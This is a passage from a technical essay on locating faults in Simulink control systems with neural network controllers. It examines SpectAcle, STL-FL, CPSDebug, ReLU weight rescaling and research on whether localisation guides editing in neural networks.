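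Each test input in the SpectAcle experiments consists of ten intervals, and the lead car's acceleration is constant within each. If these intervals were ten independent situations, a neuron active in only 30% of situations would be active at least once in $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%, of runs. Situations within a run resemble one another, so the true share would be lower, but many neurons would still be covered in nearly every test.

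The following invented cases use the same 27 failing and 73 passing tests:

| Runs in which the neuron is active at least once | ef | ep | Tarantula | Ochiai | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 27 | 73 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| All 27 failing, 40 passing | 27 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 5 passing only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights of all the neurons in the first row remain tied. Even where scores differ between neurons, the 15 weights that feed one neuron share a record, so the list separates neurons but not the weights that feed the same neuron.

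The rule can also miss the faulty weight. In the earlier calculation for a single neuron, changing one weight from -0.2 to -0.3 was enough to turn the neuron off. If a fault keeps a neuron off throughout the failing runs, the faulty weight has an ef of 0 and is placed at the bottom of the ranking. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's failure to activate can cause a wrong action, but leave this case to future work.

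Other activation functions separate the neurons less. A sigmoid neuron, for example, always outputs a positive number, so it always counts as active and all the sigmoid neurons stay tied. Recording activation separately for each inference helps more. In the SpectAcle experiments, a baseline of this kind beat random selection but did worse than SpectAcle.

### Methods that record signals

The remaining methods compare values, and the 45 hidden neurons supply 45 signals to compare.

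STL-FL first searches for a passing test close to the failing one. This step works unchanged with a neural network controller, because it only varies the inputs and reads the robustness. The problem is the next step, which looks for the first signals that differ between the two runs. Suppose the lead car's acceleration differs from second 5 onwards. The acceleration affects the speed and the gap only through Integrator blocks, so a network that reads the gap and the speeds still receives identical inputs at second 5. Bartocci and colleagues examine only the first time step with a difference, so STL-FL would return the part of the diagram that models the lead car.

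If the network reads the changed input directly, all its neurons differ from the first moment, because Simulink computes every layer within one time step. With no order to follow, the method can only compare the sizes of the differences, and it marks the signals above the average. Say the input changes by 0.1, and four active neurons in the first layer multiply it by 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. Their outputs change by 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08, with an average of 0.04, so STL-FL marks the first and the last. If the faulty weight belongs to a different input, the correct network would produce the same list, because the method is measuring how sensitive each neuron is to the input that changed.

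The version of STL-FL that uses a correct reference model does not help either. It uses the reference only to judge whether the faulty model's outputs are right. To locate the fault, it still compares two similar tests run on the faulty model, so it has the same problems with the neurons.

CPSDebug learns rules from passing runs and looks for the first rule that the failing run breaks. Some rules are useless on a network, such as "never negative", which holds for the output of every ReLU neuron, faulty or not. A more basic problem is that the passing runs also use the faulty weight, so the rules would describe how the faulty network behaves when it happens to succeed. This problem did not arise in the aircraft experiments, because Bartocci and colleagues ran the passing tests on a model without the fault. In the transmission experiments, they ran all the tests on the faulty model, and CPSDebug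 still found a wrong entry in a lookup table. But a run uses only some entries of a table, and CPSDebug records which ones. Such a record would not help with a network, because every run uses the faulty weight.

CPSDebug could still detect that a neuron that was zero in every passing run became active in the failing one. This would show that the network was in an unusual state, which is likely just before two cars get too close, whatever the cause. Neurons might also leave their usual ranges one after another as the gap shrinks, but the order would depend on how wide each range was and would not show how a fault spread.

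The matrix method by Singh and Saha runs into a limit that is easy to calculate. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value during the violation, the output of every ReLU neuron $j$, in any layer, has the form

$$n_j = a_j\, d_{rel} + b_j\, v_{rel} + c_j\, v_{ego} + e_j$$

where $d_{rel}$, $v_{rel}$ and $v_{ego}$ are the gap, the relative speed and the ego car's speed, and the other numbers are fixed. The matrix has one column for each neuron, and all 45 are therefore combinations of four: the three inputs and a constant. After at most four selections, nothing is left of the remaining columns. This looks like a large reduction, but any four independent neurons carry the same information, so being selected says nothing about being faulty.

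The neuron that the method selects first depends on how the weights are scaled. If an engineer multiplies one ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network still returns the same acceleration for every input. But that neuron's column becomes ten times as long, so the method may well select it first. Once a neuron is selected, the repair step has no obvious number to tune, because a neuron in the second or third layer has 15 incoming weights and a bias.

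### What real controllers look like

Real controllers also have ordinary blocks around the network. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) examined 62 Simulink models from research projects, MathWorks examples and verification competitions, half with traditional controllers and half with AI-enabled ones. They separated each controller from its plant, extracted its blocks at every level and sorted them into categories. They also asked 13 practitioners to assess 12 of the models, but did not run any fault localisation tools.

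The traditional and AI-enabled controllers consist mostly of the same kinds of blocks. Ports, interfaces and subsystems, which organise a diagram and route its signals, make up 68.8% of the blocks in the traditional controllers and 72.0% in the AI-enabled ones. The control law is a small part of both. In one electric motor controller, a learned block replaces the control law while the structure around it stays the same.

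The groups differ more in their constraint blocks, such as Saturation, which caps a signal, and Rate Limiter, which caps how fast it changes. These blocks help with fault localisation because they typically act in only some runs and their limits have intended values. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of models and also includes logic blocks, which make comparisons and combine conditions.

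| Controllers | Models | With constraint blocks | With logic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 31 | 10 (32.3%) | 12 (38.7%) |
| AI-enabled | 31 | 4 (12.9%) | 24 (77.4%) |
| – deep reinforcement learning | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| – fuzzy logic | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| – plain DNN | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that AI-enabled controllers handle constraints during training, for example through penalties in the reward, so the constraints do not appear in the diagram. If such a controller exceeds a limit, the engineer has no block to trace the violation to. A manual review may not reveal that the blocks are missing. Constraint blocks are rarer in AI-enabled controllers than in traditional ones, yet the practitioners rated them as more essential there (3.1 against 2.5 out of 5). Yusuf and Gaaloul suspect that the practitioners took blocks that only transform a signal to be constraints.

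The evidence that constraint blocks disappear is weaker than it looks from the totals. The 23 reinforcement learning controllers account for the whole drop, and they share a standard wrapper that makes them nearly identical, as Yusuf and Gaaloul point out. Four of the other eight AI-enabled controllers have constraint blocks, compared with only 10 of the 31 traditional ones.

Only three of the 62 models have a plain DNN controller, the type that most of the SpectAcle benchmarks use. Two of the three have constraint blocks, but none has a logic block, and 24.1% of their blocks do arithmetic, compared with 8.1% in the traditional controllers. This mix resembles the expanded network, which has many multiplications and no conditions. The resemblance is expected because the study counted the blocks inside a network together with those around it. The combined count also makes it impossible to tell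 how much ordinary structure surrounds a network, and three models are too few to generalise from.

### What the classic methods can still find

Some classic methods never look inside the controller, so they work the same way when it is a neural network. Trace diagnostics, for example, needs only the requirement and the recorded signals. Lyu and colleagues use it in SpectAcle to find when a violation begins, even though they describe the classic methods as not applicable. Delta debugging repeatedly shrinks a failing input for as long as the test still fails, so it needs only a verdict on each test. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) also works without looking inside the controller, explaining failures of Simulink models, including adaptive cruise control, through the inputs that cause them.

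The plant keeps its ordinary blocks as well. The four plants in the SpectAcle benchmarks have between 11 and 153 of them:

| Plant | What the controller regulates | Blocks in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Water level | 11 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Gap and speed | 49 |
| Steam condenser | Pressure | 55 |
| Fuel system of an engine | Ratio of air to fuel | 153 |

An engineer can check the water tank's 11 blocks by hand, but a tool is useful for the fuel system's 153. The fuel system's signals have physical meanings and units, and its integrators and delays make the order of deviations visible. Replacing the controller can even add ordinary blocks. Yusuf and Gaaloul compared eight systems in 2025 and found that the versions with reinforcement learning had on average 25.7% more core functional blocks and 20.5% more connections.

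Many of the faults in the classic experiments were not in the control law. Of the 80 faults that Bartocci and colleagues planted to test STL-FL, 32 imitate faulty sensors, 23 faulty hardware and 13 lost or delayed messages, and only 12 are wrong operators in blocks. A sensor can get stuck whether a Switch block or a neural network uses its reading. In the aircraft model, CPSDebug also traced a failure to a loss of pressure in two of the three hydraulic systems, although it marked 44 of the 426 signals as suspicious. All these experiments used classic controllers, so they provide only indirect evidence that the methods locate such faults equally well when the controller is a neural network.

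The classic methods may be most useful for establishing whether the network is at fault. Suppose the car's radar overstates the gap to the car ahead by 10 metres from second 20 onwards. The simulation contains both the measured gap and the true one, which is the difference between the two cars' positions, so the engineer can compare them. CPSDebug would not learn by itself that the two should match, because it discards one of any two signals that track each other almost exactly, but the engineer can add this as a requirement. A similar check compares the acceleration the controller commands with the acceleration the car delivers about half a second later. If both checks hold until the cars get too close, the controller becomes the most likely source of the fault.

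Checks like these are safer than rules about usual ranges. A bad command from the network soon pushes the speed and the gap outside their usual ranges, so the plant looks abnormal even though every part of it works. But however badly the network drives, the measured gap still equals the true gap.

SpectAcle skips this step. Lyu and colleagues assume that every violation results from wrong decisions by the controller, because the controller is the main component that determines how the system behaves. This holds in their experiments because each original system passed all 100 of its tests, and they then changed only weights. In a real car, the brakes might deliver only half the deceleration that the network commands. The tests would fail, and SpectAcle would build its spectra from those failures and still return a ranked list of weights. If an engineer tuned those weights until the tests passed,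 the brakes would still be faulty, and the network would compensate by commanding twice as much deceleration.

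## Why the network's parts cannot be judged one by one

An engineer can read every weight in a neural network controller, and Simulink can record every neuron's output at every time step. The network is still opaque because nobody has stated what any of these numbers is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, traces this to the way people build them: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Lyu and colleagues chose the training data, the number of neurons and the training algorithm for their cruise control networks, but not the purpose of any weight. The algorithm adjusts the weights only to reduce the total error.

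A few tiny networks show what follows when a part has neither the written purpose nor the intended value of a Gain block.

### Two gains in series

Suppose a distance sensor returns a voltage. One Gain block multiplies it by 2 to convert volts to metres. A second multiplies the metres by 3 to get the car's maximum allowed speed at that distance, in kilometres per hour. Together they should multiply the voltage by 6, but in tests they multiply it by 8. The first gain may be about 2.67 instead of 2, the second may be 4 instead of 3, or both may be slightly off. Tests that compare only the voltage with the final speed cannot distinguish these cases, because all of them give the same speed for every voltage.

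The engineer can tell which gain is wrong by checking the signal between the blocks. At 5 volts it should be 10 metres, and the engineer can check the real distance with a tape measure, which serves as a local oracle. If the signal is 10, the second gain is wrong, and if it is 13.3, the first one is.

Now take a network with one input $x$, one hidden neuron and one output $u$:

$$u = w_2 \cdot \text{relu}(w_1 x)$$

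For positive $x$ and $w_1$, this equals $w_1 w_2 x$. If $w_1 w_2$ should be 6 but is 8, reducing either weight by a quarter corrects the controller. The middle signal does not help identify the faulty weight, because it is not a distance or any other measurable quantity. Training could have reached the correct product with weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 12 and 0.5. Unless someone knows what the weights were before the fault, the question of which one is wrong has no answer.

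Lyu and colleagues knew the right weights in the SpectAcle experiments because they had planted the faults themselves. An engineer whose controller is faulty after training has no record of what the weights should be.

### One controller, many sets of weights

Neurons in larger ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way. The earlier example used a factor of 10, but multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged, because relu($cz$) equals $c$ times relu($z$).

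This makes it hard to define a faulty weight. The table shows a hypothetical neuron in a cruise control network with one hidden layer. A fault has changed the neuron's weight for the ego car's speed from -0.2 to -0.3.

| Version | Gap | Relative speed | Ego speed | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | -0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Faulty | 0.5 | 1 | -0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Repaired by restoring the weight | 0.5 | 1 | -0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
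| Repaired by changing the other four numbers | 0.75 | 1.5 | -0.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The last row is the original neuron with $c$ = 1.5, so it behaves exactly like the original even though it contains the supposedly faulty -0.3. That number is therefore wrong only in combination with the other four.

An engineer may still prefer the repair that changes one number to the one that changes four. This is sensible if the fault began as a single changed weight, and in this example it identifies the right repair. It does not help the engineer choose between the two weights in series, because either repair changes one number.

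The exact rescaling depends on ReLU. With tanh, another common activation function, an engineer can flip the signs of a neuron's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's output, but cannot rescale them freely. Gain blocks in series can also be rescaled, but their signals have units, so an engineer can notice if a signal labelled in metres reads ten times too high.

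Rescaling also affects attempts to measure which neurons matter. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) analyses a small network the way a control engineer would analyse a machine. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around one input, then measures how strongly each neuron responds to the input and how strongly the output responds to each neuron. It uses these measurements to calculate a few internal "modes", which are combinations of neurons, and an importance score for each neuron.

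Suppose a ReLU network has one input, one output and two active hidden neurons that react equally to the input. Moon's formula gives each neuron half of the total importance. If an engineer rescales the first neuron with $c$ = 10, its share rises to 100/101, or about 99%, although the network still computes the same function. The strength of the mode as a whole does not change either. Moon's examples use smoother activation functions that do not allow exact rescaling, but the formula is also meant for ReLU networks.

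### Neurons that back each other up

Consider a network whose last step is

$$u = 1 - \text{relu}(1 - h_1 - h_2)$$

where $u$ is a braking command, 1 for full braking and 0 for none, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of two neurons. In one inference, both neurons output 1 and the car brakes hard for no reason. An engineer tries to find the cause by setting the neurons to zero:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Braking command $u$ |
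|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either neuron does not change the command, while removing both stops the braking. A search that tests one neuron at a time would therefore rule out both. Gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, are also zero here, because the sum inside the relu is -1 and a small change in either neuron leaves the command at 1. Forward impact, the measure SpectAcle uses to rank weights, includes such a gradient and would be zero for every weight that feeds these two neurons.

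Better definitions of a cause handle this case. Lyu and colleagues summarise one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which requires that the cause comes before the effect, that the effect would not have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same, and that no smaller part of the cause would do. The pair of neurons meets these conditions, but neither neuron does alone, so the pair counts as the cause. Lyu and colleagues discuss the definition for control actions rather than neurons, and leave a method based on it to future work.

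Backups are also common in classic systems. The aircraft elevator model, for example, has two position sensors. The engineers who drew the model included the second sensor as a backup, so they know to test the two together. In a trained network, however, nobody knows in advance which neurons back each other up.

### Faults that training spreads out

A mistyped constant in a classic controller is wrong in one place, but a mistake in a neural network's training data affects many of its weights, because training adjusts all of them at once, each in proportion to its effect on the error.

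Suppose the two weights in series start at the correct values, 2 and 3, and training continues on data in which the output is wrongly 8 times the input. A small change in $w_1$ affects the output in proportion to $w_2$, and a small change in $w_2$ affects it in proportion to $w_1$, so at first $w_1$ changes one and a half times as fast as $w_2$. If the steps are small, training ends near 2.42 and 3.30, whose product is 8. The first weight is now 21% too high and the second 10% too high. A typing error that gave the same product by changing only one weight would have left the other correct, with values of 2.67 and 3, or 2 and 4.

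In a network with 450 weights, the same mistake could shift hundreds of them slightly, and none might look unusual. A ranking could then correctly place the weights that had moved the most at the top and still not lead the engineer to anything like the 0.4 in the Gain block.

The faults in the SpectAcle experiments do not test this, because each is confined to between one and five changed weights, in networks of 18 to 675 weights. To imitate bad training, Lyu and colleagues chose realistic new values at random from the network's original range of weights, widened by half.

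Their procedure also suggests that a single weight seldom explains a moderate number of failures. They tried up to 20 random values for each weight and kept a change only if between 10% and 90% of the 100 tests still passed. They found such a value for 11 of the 675 weights in the larger steam condenser network, and for 39 of the 450 in the larger cruise control network when testing the requirement on distance and speed. For every other weight, each value they tried made either fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the tests fail. A trained controller that fails a third of its tests may therefore have no single weight that causes the failures, though 20 values per weight are too few to be sure.

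### Small networks can be searched and analysed

An engineer can test a weight without knowing what it is for, by changing it and running the car again. Networks this small also allow a nearly exhaustive search of the weights, one at a time. Trying 20 values for each of the 450 weights takes 9,000 runs of the test suite. One run took Lyu and colleagues about five and a half minutes, so the whole search would take about five weeks on their server.

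An engineer has good reason to suspect a weight if it is the only one that can be changed to make every test pass. But if changing any one of 40 weights would work, the engineer has 40 possible repairs and still doesn't know which weight is faulty. Searching for faults in two weights is impractical because 450 weights form 101,025 pairs, and trying 20 values for each weight would take more than 400 years.

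Small networks also allow formal analysis. As long as the same ReLU neurons stay active, the whole cruise control network, like each of its neurons, reduces to a linear formula in the gap, the relative speed and the ego car's speed:

$$u = K_1\, d_{rel} + K_2\, v_{rel} + K_3\, v_{ego} + K_0$$

This is an ordinary linear controller, and an engineer can judge its gains. For example, $K_1$ should not be negative, because a larger gap is no reason to brake harder.

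The number of such linear controllers is limited. The 15 neurons in the first layer divide the possible inputs into at most 576 regions, and each further layer can divide each region into at most 576 smaller ones. Three layers give at most about 191 million regions, and probably far fewer in practice. A program can go through them all, so a network of this size can be analysed as a whole. The program can prove, for instance, that the network never speeds up when the gap is below 10 metres and shrinking.

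But the analysis does not identify a faulty weight. In a network with three layers of 15 neurons, 3,375 paths connect the gap to the acceleration, and each active path contributes the product of four weights to $K_1$. If $K_1$ is negative, the engineer knows in which traffic situations the controller is wrong, but can correct it by changing weights on any of many paths. Rescaling a neuron does not change any of the four numbers in the formula, so analysing what the network computes cannot show which scaling was right.

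Which neurons matter also depends on the situation. In Moon's examples, when some neurons saturate and barely respond to further changes in the input, the dominant mode shifts to other neurons. A ranking of neurons made while the car cruises may therefore not apply while it brakes.

### Giving names to what happens inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. In September 2025, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reported relatively little such work on robots. A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. By October 2026, *RoboIRS* (2026) listed several studies that had found internal features in these models and changed the robot's behaviour by adjusting those features.

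Single neurons are often hard to label. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and its method includes a manual check to exclude such neurons. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the robot network's internal values as a sum of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a pattern across many neurons.

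Ahmed and colleagues' method, MIND, starts with a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper about to close". It names a feature after a concept if the concept holds almost every time the feature is active, and keeps the name only if this is also true in recordings not used to choose it. For concepts about the robot's next action, the researchers also hold the feature at a high value while the robot runs. In OpenVLA, one of three models they tested, this raised the share of steps in which the arm made the named motion from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 kinds of motion. No single neuron in the same model received a name that passed these tests.

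These names let an engineer distinguish failures that look identical from outside. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. If the "about to close" feature is active while "near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the gripper closed too early, rather than that the network misjudged the bowl's position. This is close to a local oracle, because the engineer can check in a simulator whether the gripper really is near the bowl.

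An inactive feature provides weaker evidence than an active one. The naming test ensures that the concept is true when the feature is active, but a feature can pass the test and still be inactive at many moments when the concept is true. Naming a feature also does not identify a faulty weight. Ahmed and colleagues aim to explain failures and do not offer a repair.

It is unclear whether any of this would work on a cruise controller. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the mixed-up neurons to a large model representing more quantities than a layer has neurons. A cruise controller with 45 neurons and three inputs may not have this shortage of neurons. Its neurons could still be hard to interpret, because each may compute an arbitrary mixture of gap and speeds that engineers have no word for.

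### Does the location tell an engineer where to edit?

Fault localisation is useful only if the place it identifies is a good place to make the repair. Engineers take this for granted in block diagrams. Researchers have tested it in neural networks, mainly language models, and have often found only a weak link between the place identified and how well a repair there works.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, stores facts. They located each fact with causal tracing. The model first completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The researchers then scramble the words "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops sharply. They then copy the internal values of a few layers from the first run into the scrambled one. If "Seattle" becomes likely again,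 those layers carried the information.

They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to replace the fact with a false one. Over 652 facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At the layer the editing method normally uses, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had located there.

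A well-chosen location may have no advantage over a random one, even when the edits are improved. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness. A standard method picks the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the components that pass information between words) whose values best distinguish true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these 16 heads made the model more truthful than a simple edit to random heads did. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often did just as well, and both matched retraining across the whole model. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough on their own.

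Lyu and colleagues treat successful repairs as a sign that the weights SpectAcle found were responsible for the faulty behaviour. They did not try to repair the same controllers by changing randomly chosen weights. Without that comparison, a successful repair shows only that changing the chosen weights can correct the behaviour, and changing many other weights might correct it too.

Localisation methods might also find the wrong places. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose the location themselves. They trained new facts into only a random tenth of the units thought to store facts. Then they made the model forget those facts by changing either that tenth or a different random tenth. They found no significant difference in how well the model forgot the target facts and kept the others, for any of four unlearning methods on two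 models. Each comparison rests on five repetitions, so they could have missed small differences.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in known weights, but reached a more favourable view of localisation. They measured whether existing methods for removing facts changed the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method that was best at removing email addresses scored 0.515, so it suppressed them almost without regard to where they were stored. A simple method that was given the true location scored 0.915, and it also let the fewest deleted addresses resurface when the models were later trained on other personal data.

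The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues measured what the models answered right after the change, while Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether the change lasted. The location of a change may matter little for passing a test but more for making a repair last. The claim about lasting repairs is less certain, because the main comparison in *LACUNA* is between the informed method and different algorithms, not the same algorithm applied to randomly chosen weights. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method was also as good as the informed method at keeping the information from resurfacing.

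The strongest evidence for localisation comes from a case where the researchers knew what an intermediate value should be. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) studied facts about which sport an athlete plays. Language models seem to look up the sport in some layers and turn it into an answer in later ones. The researchers found the lookup layers by training simple classifiers to read the sport from the model's internal values and noting where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. Edits to those layers remained more effective when the question became multiple choice and after the model was retrained on half of the edited facts. Editing layers chosen only for their effect on the final answer often worked no better than editing the whole model.

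This resembles iSimFL, in which verdicts on the outputs of inner subsystems halved the share of blocks an engineer had to inspect. In both cases people knew the right value at a point inside the system. Researchers can use a classifier to look for "basketball" because anyone can check which sport an athlete plays. No such value is known for a cruise control network unless an engineer shows that part of it computes, say, the safe distance.

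Studies from 2026 have not produced a general rule for choosing which parts of a network to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the layers identified by tracing matched the best layers to edit almost perfectly in one model (correlation 0.98) but only loosely in another (0.33). Different localisation methods agreed with one another in both models, so careless tracing does not explain the gap. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found no low-compute measurement that predicts whether a local edit will beat ordinary retraining. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the best places to edit are rarely active units, regardless of what those units represent.

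Which parts appear to be at fault can also depend on the size of the parts examined. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), large components that matter for one task tend to matter for many others, while the neurons that matter for a task vary from one example to the next. A tool that ranks layers and a tool that ranks neurons may therefore direct an engineer to different parts of the network, even if both rankings are correct.

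All these experiments used language models with billions of parameters, which can be repaired in far more ways than a controller with 50 weights. Location may therefore still matter in a small controller, but the experiments show that its importance needs to be tested separately, with random locations for comparison.

### Which version of the claim survives

For controllers of this size, finding the components responsible for an inference is the easier part of the problem, although Lyu and colleagues call it difficult. An engineer can change a weight or a group of weights and measure the effect, but there are soon too many possible groups to test them all.

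It is much harder to show that a weight is wrong than to show that it contributed to the braking command. The Gain block set to 0.4 is wrong because a document specifies 1.4. A weight in an ordinary trained network has no correct value independent of the other weights, and the network's behaviour does not determine one. This version of the opacity claim still holds, whether the network has two weights or 675. It would not hold for a controller designed from the start so that its internal values have a checkable meaning.

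It also does not apply when a good copy of the network exists. If a controller worked last week and a memory error then changed one of its weights, an engineer can subtract the old weights from the new ones and find the fault in seconds. The planted faults in the SpectAcle experiments are of this kind, except that the tool has no access to the original network. If a controller was already faulty when its training ended, there is no good copy to compare it with.

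## Why a single control action has no right answer to compare with

By 2019, researchers had tools for locating faults in image classifiers, even though these networks are as opaque as DNN controllers and usually much larger. The tools rely on labels that give the right answer for every test image, such as "7" for a handwritten seven, so each output is plainly right or wrong. Nobody can supply such a label for a single control action, such as an acceleration of -1.2 metres per second squared.

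### Tools that start from a label

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies spectrum-based fault localisation to neurons. It treats each image as one test, which passes if the network's answer matches the label, and counts a neuron as executed if its output exceeds a threshold. This gives every hidden neuron the usual four counts, which the Tarantula, Ochiai or D* formula turns into a suspiciousness score. If two neurons tie, the one closer to the output ranks higher.

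Nobody knows which neurons of an ordinary trained classifier are faulty, so Eniser and colleagues tested the ranking indirectly. They took correctly classified images and altered them slightly to raise the outputs of the top-ranked neurons. In a digit classifier with eight layers of 20 neurons, targeting the top ten neurons reduced accuracy on these images to 13%, compared with 87% for ten random neurons. The top-ranked neurons can therefore push the network into errors, but their weights may still be correct, because a well-trained neuron with a strong influence on the output could cause the same drop.

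*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) ranks whole paths of neurons through the layers instead of single neurons. It reports a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. The method also needs labelled images.

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) ranks weights by two measures. The first is the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. The second measure, forward impact, is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from, so a weight of 0.5 on a neuron that outputs 4 has an impact of 2. *Arachne* keeps the two measures separate because a weight can contribute a lot to an output without being the reason the output is wrong. From the weights with the highest gradients,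 it selects those that no other weight beats on both measures.

A search algorithm then looks for better values for the selected weights. In one image classifier, this reduced the most frequent type of misclassification by 27.5%. The 2019 version considers only weights that lead into the output layer. The larger cruise control network has 15 such weights, none of which is among the 450 that Lyu and colleagues count. Sohn and colleagues also ask whether a misbehaving network contains a "fault" at all, since nobody introduced one, and leave the question open.

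Even with labels, a tool's results depend on which failures it counts together. Lyu and colleagues report that Duran and colleagues extended DeepFault and found that pooling different kinds of misclassification can give worse results, because one kind masks another. In an invented example of this masking, there are ten failures of kind X, ten of kind Y and 20 passing tests.

| Neuron | Active in X failures | Active in Y failures | Active in passing tests | Ochiai, X and Y pooled | Ochiai, X only |
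|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Neuron A is active in every X failure and neuron B in every Y failure, but the ranking that pools both kinds of failure puts neuron C first. Controllers have the same problem. The harder cruise control requirement fails if the car gets too close or if it exceeds 30 metres per second, so a tool that uses only the overall verdict counts late braking and speeding as one kind of failure.

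### Faults in the training program

Other tools look for mistakes in the program that trains the network, such as a wrong learning rate (which sets how much each training step changes the weights) or a wrong activation function. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat et al., 2021), an early example, detected faults in 34 of 40 buggy models and located 21 of them.

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four later tools on 22 faulty programs, 13 with artificial faults and nine with real ones. The real faults came from a collection of 58, of which earlier researchers could reliably reproduce only nine. The best average recall, the share of actual faults that a tool reported, was 0.31. The best average precision, the share of reported faults that were actually present, was 0.23, from a different tool. One tool, UMLAUT, advised switching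 the last layer to the softmax activation function in 20 of the 22 programs, although most of those 20 already used it.

Comparing the tools' output only with the known fix was part of the problem. Humbatova and colleagues looked for other changes that worked at least as well, and found some for 18 of the 22 programs. When they also accepted these alternatives, the recall of the best tool, DeepFD, rose to 0.61. They report its precision as 0.41, but its precision values for the individual programs average only 0.37.

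An engineer could run such a tool on the program that trained a cruise control network, but the tool would report a wrong learning rate or activation function rather than a wrong weight. There is also hardly any evidence that these tools work for control. All but one of the 22 programs train classifiers. The exception trains a network to predict a number, as a controller does, and none of the four tools found that program's wrong learning rate. Humbatova and colleagues left out a network that drives a simulated car because one of the tools could not handle it.

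### Three obstacles

In their paper on temporal neuron activation, Lyu and colleagues name three obstacles for tools such as DeepFault: a single control action has no right answer to compare with, a failure results from a series of actions, and engineers cannot analyse the controller apart from the plant.

Anyone can feed the network a gap and two speeds and read off the acceleration, so this last obstacle does not hold literally. But the acceleration alone does not show whether the network works. The obstacle is therefore mostly a consequence of the missing right answer, which is how Lyu and colleagues derive it. The plant does add one difficulty, because it determines which inputs the network receives. A network that brakes late will receive small gaps that a good controller would never produce. Lyu and colleagues exclude networks used only for perception, such as one that recognises the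 car ahead in a camera image, because engineers can test those in isolation.

Arachne's gradient shows exactly what is missing without a label. For a controller with one output $u$, the gradient for a weight $w$ is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial w}$$

A program can compute the second factor, the weight's effect on the acceleration, without a label. The first factor depends on the label, which is the right acceleration $u^*$. For the loss $(u - u^*)^2$, it is $2(u - u^*)$. This factor is the same for every weight, so within a single inference the label does not affect the order of the weights, as long as the action was wrong.

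When there are several inferences, an engineer needs the label to rank the weights, because the ranking depends on which actions were wrong. Suppose weight A has an effect of 3 on the first action and 1 on the second, while weight B has effects of 1 and 4. If only the first action was wrong, by 2, the gradients are 12 for A and 4 for B, so A ranks higher. If only the second was wrong, by the same amount, the gradients are 4 for A and 16 for B, so B ranks higher.

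The classic controller that the cruise control networks learned to imitate could provide labels. It never violated the requirement in the runs that supplied the training data, so an engineer could compare each of a network's actions with what the classic controller would have done in the same state, though SpectAcle does not do this.

Comparing a network's actions with the classic controller's would need care, because a deviation is not necessarily an error. After training, the larger cruise control network had a mean squared error of about 0.0075, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.09 metres per second squared, but it still passed all 100 tests. A faulty network can also bring the car into states that never occurred in training, where nobody has checked the classic controller's actions. A network trained by reinforcement learning may have no classic controller to compare with.

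### Braking a tenth of a second too late

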